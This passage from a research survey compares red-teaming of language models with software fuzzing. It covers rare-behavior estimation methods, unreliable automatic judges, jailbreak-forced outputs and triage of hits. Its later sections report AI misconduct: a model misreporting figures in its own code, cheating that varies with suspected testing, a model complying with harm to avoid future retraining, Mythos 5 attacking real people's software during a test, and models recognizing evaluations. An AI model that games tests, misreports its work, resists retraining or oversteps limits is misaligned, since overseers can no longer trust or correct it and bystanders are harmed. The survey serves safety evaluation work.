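They reduce this problem by mixing in the target's token probabilities, or by letting the proposal model write only the first few tokens before the target takes over. Once a response has begun to comply with a harmful request, the target will often continue by itself. The tokens the target writes don't affect the weight, because the probability of sampling them equals their probability under the target. An automatic procedure chooses the strength of the push, the amount of mixing and the point at which to switch.

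The estimates from 1,000 responses generally agreed with those from plain sampling of 10,000. Across all the tests, which also covered flattery and hallucination, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and it could estimate rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 responses. It needs access to the model's weights. It usually underestimates the rate if the proposal model misbehaves in different ways from the target, for the same reason as in the example with two trigger words.

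### Moving samples to promising partial responses

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) also estimates the rate for one prompt, but samples every token from the original model instead of using a proposal model. The method saves effort by copying partial responses that look likely to end in the behavior and dropping some of the others, much as a power schedule gives more energy to promising seeds. Unlike a power schedule, it gives each partial response a weight to keep the final estimate correct.

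Suppose the tester starts 100 responses, each with a weight of 0.01. At the first checkpoint, 98 look ordinary and two look promising.

1. The tester puts them into two groups, with total weights of 0.98 and 0.02.
2. Each group gets 50 places. The tester fills them by drawing from the group at random, which drops many of the ordinary responses and copies the promising ones about 25 times each.
3. Each group's weight is divided equally among its members, so an ordinary response now has a weight of 0.0196 and a promising one has 0.0004.
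4. The model continues all 100 responses. If five of the promising ones end in the behavior and no others do, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002.

With plain sampling, the two promising responses would each have had about a 10 percent chance of ending in the behavior. The tester would most likely not have seen the behavior at all, and seeing it once would have given an estimated rate of 0.01.

Liu and colleagues proved that the estimate is correct on average however the tester groups the responses, but poor groups make individual estimates unreliable. Early in a response, there may be nothing harmful for a classifier to detect, so the team groups responses by their activations at first and switches to the classifier's score later.

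This was tested on a tiny story-writing model, with a prompt that led to a toxic story about 1.24 times in 100,000. Each run had a budget of 14,336 samples. The spread in the table is the standard deviation between runs.

| Method | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Spread | Runs with no hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped by activations, then by score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% |
| Grouped by score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% |
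| Grouped at random | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% |

By the standard formula, plain sampling with this budget would have a spread of about 2.9. The best version of Weighted Ensemble was therefore as precise as plain sampling with 2.16 times as many samples, while grouping by score alone was worse than not grouping. Importance sampling was also worse than plain sampling here, despite its 10- to 20-fold gain in Angell and colleagues' tests. Even the best method had a spread larger than the rate, so the estimate from a single run could be far off. The small differences between the average estimates mean little, because the reference rate is based on only around 13 hits in about a million samples.

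On harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,024 samples, Weighted Ensemble's estimates were closer to the reference rates than importance sampling's in all three reported categories. Two of the reference rates were between 2 and 4 percent, high enough that plain sampling should do about as well. The clearest gain was in the rarest category, where the reference rate was 0.25 percent.

Weighted Ensemble's samples can also be reused more reliably if the definition of the behavior changes after the test. When Liu and colleagues broadened their definition of toxicity and reused the old samples, importance sampling underestimated the new rate by up to 58 percent, because its proposal model had concentrated on the original behavior and seldom produced the milder cases the new definition included. Weighted Ensemble's estimates were much closer because its samples still represented everything the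 original model might write.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Logit Path Extrapolation also estimates the rate for one prompt. It needs a less safe variant of the model, for example one from which someone has removed the tendency to refuse. At every token, the tester computes the scores that each model gives before converting them to probabilities, and mixes them in the proportion

α × original + (1 − α) × less safe variant.

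At α = 0 the mixture is the less safe variant, and at α = 1 it is the original model. The tester measures how often the mixture shows the behavior at several values of α where the behavior is still fairly common, then extrapolates to α = 1. In tests on Qwen 3 4B, the logarithm of the rate fell roughly in a straight line as α increased, once the rate was below 50 percent. If the rate were 10 percent at α = 0.6 and 1 percent at α = 0.7, the estimate for the original model would be one in 100,000.

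The test was to predict which harmful requests, each refused by the model 100 times in a row, it would answer at least once in 100,000 tries. Extrapolation did this as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses, and it also beat importance sampling. This saving applies to separating riskier prompts from safer ones, and the estimated rates themselves could be less accurate.

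The line may not stay straight as far as α = 1. The two models may also misbehave in different ways. For example, the original model might show one form of the behavior once in 10,000 responses and another once in a million, while the less safe variant shows only the second. The tester would then extrapolate from the second form alone and could get a rate a hundred times too low.

### From one prompt back to many

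An accurate rate for one prompt may say little about even a slight rewording. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B was about one in 8 million. For one of the rewordings it was 28 percent. (Estimates as low as the first are hard to check, since 10,000 plain samples would almost certainly contain no hits.)

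Angell and colleagues therefore combined the two kinds of estimate. They used importance sampling to find the rate for each of the 7,725 rewordings, then used 30 percent of the rewordings to predict how likely the rest were to include one above a given rate. The predictions were reliable, but they extrapolated only from about 2,300 prompts to 5,400, and all the prompts were versions of requests chosen for being harmful. Estimating how often a behavior will occur in use would require a realistic sample of what users ask, and the researchers leave modeling such prompts to future work.

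## How can one tell that a hit is a real instance of the behavior?

A program that writes past the end of a buffer may keep running without visible problems, so testers often build it with a memory-error detector such as AddressSanitizer. The detector checks memory accesses as the program runs, stops at the first illegal one, and reports the type of error and its location. Kim and colleagues found that testers can still attribute the error to the wrong bug, but they seldom need to debate whether an error occurred.

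A judge of model behavior gives an opinion on whether a response fits a written description, and careful people can disagree with that opinion. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automatic judges with human labels. Its researchers checked a sample of their hired labelers' decisions on whether a response was harmful, and agreed with 95 percent of them. That is good agreement by most standards, but a 5 percent error rate is 5,000 times the frequency of a behavior that appears once in 100,000 responses.

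### False alarms outnumber rare events

Suppose a search produces a million candidates, one in 100,000 shows the behavior, and the judge is wrong about 0.1 percent of the clean ones. Even if the judge catches every real case, it reports 10 real hits and about 1,000 false ones, so a flagged response has only a 1 percent chance of being real. A tester could have people review all 1,010. If each reviewer is wrong 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, the expected numbers are:

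| Stage | Real hits left | False hits left |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 10 | 1,000 |
| Confirmed by one reviewer | 9.5 | 50 |
| Confirmed by a second reviewer | 9 | 2.5 |

Directed search can improve these odds by making real cases more common among the candidates. If their share rises from one in 100,000 to one in 100, the same judge flags 10,000 real hits and 990 false ones. But this works only if the search doesn't also make false hits more common, and a search guided by the judge's verdicts favors both. If it starts from the 1,010 prompts flagged at the original rate, keeps them all as seeds and gives them equal energy, 99 percent of its new prompts will be derived from false hits.

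### How unreliable the judges are

*A Coin Flip for Safety* took 100 harmful requests from a standard test set and used five methods to get four open-weight models to comply. People then labeled 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. They rated 1,437 of them harmful, or about 22 percent. (The paper attaches the two percentages to the wrong counts.)

Four other judges then rated a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and did little better than chance. All four date from 2024, and newer models may judge better. The test was also unusually hard, because the first judge had wrongly rated every harmless response in it as harmful. The result therefore shows what a tester can expect from using one of these judges to check another judge's hits, but not how they do on ordinary responses.

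Adding judges had limited benefit because they tended to make the same mistakes. Three of the judges were right 51 to 59 percent of the time overall, but only 17 to 30 percent of the time on responses that all the other judges got wrong. For some behaviors, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong.

Repeated sampling unintentionally selects for such mistakes. One of the five methods draws up to 10,000 responses per request and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless responses, 10,000 of them would produce about ten false alarms, so the method would almost always appear to succeed against a model that never misbehaves. In one comparison, the method had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for the judge's errors and the lowest afterward.

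There is less direct evidence that optimization exploits a judge's weaknesses. One method in the study used a judge's verdicts to guide its search. As the searches went on, human ratings of harmfulness stayed roughly flat, but the judges' scores didn't rise consistently either, so the searches weren't clearly getting better at fooling the judges.

Other work has found many weaknesses in LLM judges. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested whether leading models could judge answers correctly, and found that they often accepted answers with almost no content. The highest false positive rate in that study was 80 percent, according to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). Judges that the researchers had trained to resist such answers were almost never wrong, so a known weakness can be fixed. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that optimized text can substantially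 inflate a judge's score, and that a judge's robustness depends heavily on its underlying model and the wording of its instructions.

In these experiments, the attacker could write the text that the judge read. A prompt search has less control over that text, because it can affect the judge only through the target model's responses. Still, it seems wise to confirm hits with a judge that the search never used, with a different model and different instructions, and to have people read a sample of the hits.

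### Forced outputs

*Eliciting bad contexts*, a 2025 post by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), concerns an agent that behaves well in context A but would behave badly in some related context B. For instance, it might write honest code in A and insert a backdoor in B. The tester is given A and has to find B. The post assumes that the tester can already recognize a bad context, which may make the task easier than getting a model to reveal everything it knows.

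For some uses, one can safely assume that a hit is real. One proposal is to search for inputs that make a model acting as a security monitor miss another model's attack. Because the tester planted the attack, they know that the monitor missed it, which is about as clear a failure as a crash in software fuzzing.

Even an undoubtedly bad output may be weak evidence about the model, though. The post concedes that as long as models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's training), there may always be contexts that produce bad outputs, even from a model that isn't "misbehaving" in any useful sense. The commenter mentioned earlier goes further, objecting that if enough optimization can force almost any output, a hit may reflect the power of the search rather than the model's disposition (what it tends to do without being forced).

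The commenter's evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023). Fort measured how much text one can dictate by controlling a single input position. The targets were random strings of tokens, which a model would almost never produce on its own. Fort used gradients to adjust the embedding directly instead of swapping tokens. An attempt succeeded if greedy decoding then produced the whole target string. The table shows the target length at which half the attempts succeeded.

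| Model | Parameters | Numbers per input position | Output tokens dictated by one position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million | 512 | 24 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 1,024 | 70 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 105 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78 |

(A second set of runs on the 1.4-billion-parameter model gave 119.) The length grew in proportion to the number of positions Fort controlled, so with eight positions Fort could dictate about a thousand tokens.

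Counting the bits makes this less surprising. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, one position holds 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so 128 tokens take about 2,000 bits. Fort therefore controlled about 16 bits of input for every bit of output.

A real prompt consists of tokens, which carry far less information. When Fort instead replaced prompt tokens for the smallest Pythia model, it took about 12 input tokens to force one output token, 17 to force two and 33 to force four, or roughly eight per output token for the longer targets. A better search might need fewer, but no search can force arbitrary text with fewer input tokens than output tokens. With greedy decoding, each prompt has exactly one response, so there must be at least as many possible prompts as there are texts to force.

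Fort's rate gives the tester a rough check. At that rate, a 20-token prompt can dictate only two or three tokens of output. If such a prompt leads to a coherent 200-token answer that encourages self-harm, nearly all of that answer came from the model. A short fixed target, like the toxic comments of one to three tokens in the ARCA experiments, is much easier to force, so hitting it is weaker evidence of a real behavior.

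The rate is only a guide. Two or three forced tokens may be enough if they make the model start to comply, since models often continue what they have begun. Fort's models are also small and old, and sensible text should take less forcing than random strings.

### Restricting the search

The post and its comments suggest several ways to exclude forced outputs. The simplest is to accept only plausible prompts, for example those that a language model assigns a reasonably high probability. This rules out most gibberish and keeps the search closer to what users type. One commenter would also require that the scenario seem believable to the model and that the model reason about it coherently before it behaves badly.

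A plausible prompt is neither necessary nor sufficient for a hit to be real. A fluent paragraph can pressure a model into an answer just as a strange string can. If someone has planted a backdoor that responds to a random password, an auditor wants to find the bad behavior even though the password is implausible text. Testers worried about backdoors need a separate search that isn't restricted to plausible prompts.

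A second restriction is to stay close to an ordinary context. One of the post's contributors describes the task as making the output as harmful as possible through small changes to a given input. Any difference in behavior must then come from what changed between the original input and the new one. The restriction also limits how much output the search can force. A search that may change only 16 tokens can dictate about two tokens of output at Fort's rate.

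But the contexts that matter may not be close to the original one. The post's example is an experiment in which Claude Opus chose to say harmful things to avoid saying them in future deployments. An agent that plans this way might behave badly only after deployment, in a situation that looks nothing like the test. The same contributor notes that natural inputs that activate a suspicious internal feature may look very different from the original context.

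The third restriction, like the filter Rahn and colleagues use, excludes prompts that ask for the behavior. This makes sense for behaviors such as flattery or invented citations, where an explicit request makes the result uninteresting, but not for compliance with harmful requests, where the request is part of the test. Many cases fall in between, such as the request for a casual essay about the Spring Festival. The filter is also a judge and makes its own errors.

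In reply to the comments, one of the researchers suggests that a meaningful definition would say the model is unlikely to behave badly "of its own accord" on inputs that nobody designed to cause it. This definition concerns how often the behavior occurs across prompts rather than whether one prompt can produce it. A hit is then more worrying if ordinary prompts with a similar meaning also produce the behavior, which a tester can measure.

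### Triage

Developers don't investigate every crashing input that a fuzzer saves. They usually rerun each one, cut it down to the part that matters, and group those with the same cause. A tester can treat prompts in much the same way:

1. Repeat the run. Draw new responses to the flagged prompt, since the first one got through precisely because it scored high. Suppose the judge flags three of 20 new responses. If it were merely wrong about one clean response in 1,000 at random, this would happen about once in 900,000 prompts. However, repetition doesn't remove systematic errors. A judge that mistakes any discussion of suicide for encouragement will make the same mistake 20 times. Repetition can also discard real hits, because a prompt that elicits the behavior 1 percent of the time has only an 18 percent chance of doing so in 20 responses.
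2. Shrink the prompt. Remove one sentence or attribute at a time and keep the shorter version if the behavior remains about as frequent. Each deletion needs a new estimate of the elicitation probability, so testing 20 deletions with 50 responses each takes 1,000 responses, or less than two minutes at ten a second. What remains may be an ordinary question, a hidden request for the behavior, or a string in which every token is necessary. The last of these suggests forcing.
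3. Group duplicates. Crashes have a location in the code, so developers can start by grouping those that happen in the same place. Prompts have no such location, but the tester can group them by the smallest set of attributes that still produces the behavior. A thousand hits may turn out to be one trick in a thousand wordings.
4. Test fresh variants. Have another model write new prompts with the same meaning, along with a control group that lacks the suspected cause. If 15 percent of the variants and none of the controls lead to the behavior, the tester has found a pattern that ordinary users might also trigger.

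A hit that fails the last test wasn't necessarily forced, because real behaviors can depend heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues found this when they reworded harmful requests. But a hit that disappears under every rewording matters less in ordinary use, unless someone planted the behavior.

A person should also check what the model did rather than what it reported. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tester describes reviewing runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating by Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model. The runs looked like false alarms at first because the model's explanations seemed honest, but the tester then found that it had misreported the numbers in its own code. Where an agent leaves files, code or a log of tool calls, these can serve as an oracle that, like a crash detector, depends less on opinion.

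### Programs that resist fuzzing and models that recognize tests

Besides producing false hits, a search can miss a behavior that exists, and some developers deliberately make such misses more likely. *Fuzzification* (2019) describes ways for developers to protect released programs from attackers' fuzzers. They can add delays to code that ordinary users rarely reach but fuzzers reach constantly, add meaningless branches that fill the coverage record with false progress, and disguise how data moves through the program so that taint tracking and constraint solving fail. The developers keep an unprotected copy for their own testing.

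These defenses slow the search but leave the bugs in place, so a fuzzer with enough time can still find an input that triggers one in the released program, and that input counts as a hit. A language model that recognizes a test could behave differently during it, and no amount of searching would correct for that. Its developers also don't have a copy of the model that can't recognize tests.

Models now commonly recognize that they may be under evaluation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

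A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently, and the evidence on this is mixed. In one environment designed to tempt models to cheat, peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. In ten runs, a tester would have a 2 percent chance of seeing no cheating at the 34 percent rate and a 48 percent chance at the 7 percent rate. peralice spent a few days on this work, tested only one environment, and calls the work very tentative.

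Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the other direction. All six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Giving the correct purpose and giving an incorrect one shifted the success rate substantially in opposite directions. A model's beliefs about the purpose of a test may therefore affect its behavior more than whether it recognizes that it is being tested.

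Anthropic's audit suggests that recognizing a test influences a model's choices. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for test awareness, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. A score of 6 means that the model's internals connect the awareness to a concrete choice. But cheema argues that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

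A model that suspects a test may also behave worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake. In July 2026, during a security test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the scenario in simulation. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A tester who dismissed every hit in which the model's reasoning mentions a simulation would have dismissed the original incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recommend treating such hits as important evidence of a failure.

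A negative result is weakest when the model never shows the behavior if it suspects a test. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 prompts at random from ordinary use and gets no hits. The 3/n bound on the rate would normally be 3 in 10,000. But if the model suspected a test on 96 percent of the prompts, only the other 400 count as evidence, and the bound rises 25-fold to 3 in 400, or 0.75 percent. This bound also assumes that the 400 are typical of all the prompts, but they may be mundane ones that gave the model no opportunity to misbehave.

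The 96 percent figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, but a tester who can't rule it out shouldn't rely on the stronger bound. The problem may affect directed searches more than random samples, because a prompt that steers toward misconduct can look like a test. But a search that keeps the prompts that work might gradually favor ones the model doesn't recognize as tests. Comparing test results with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen do, can measure the gap for common behaviors. For a behavior that appears once in 10 million responses, the tester would need records of tens of millions of real conversations and a judge accurate enough to search them.
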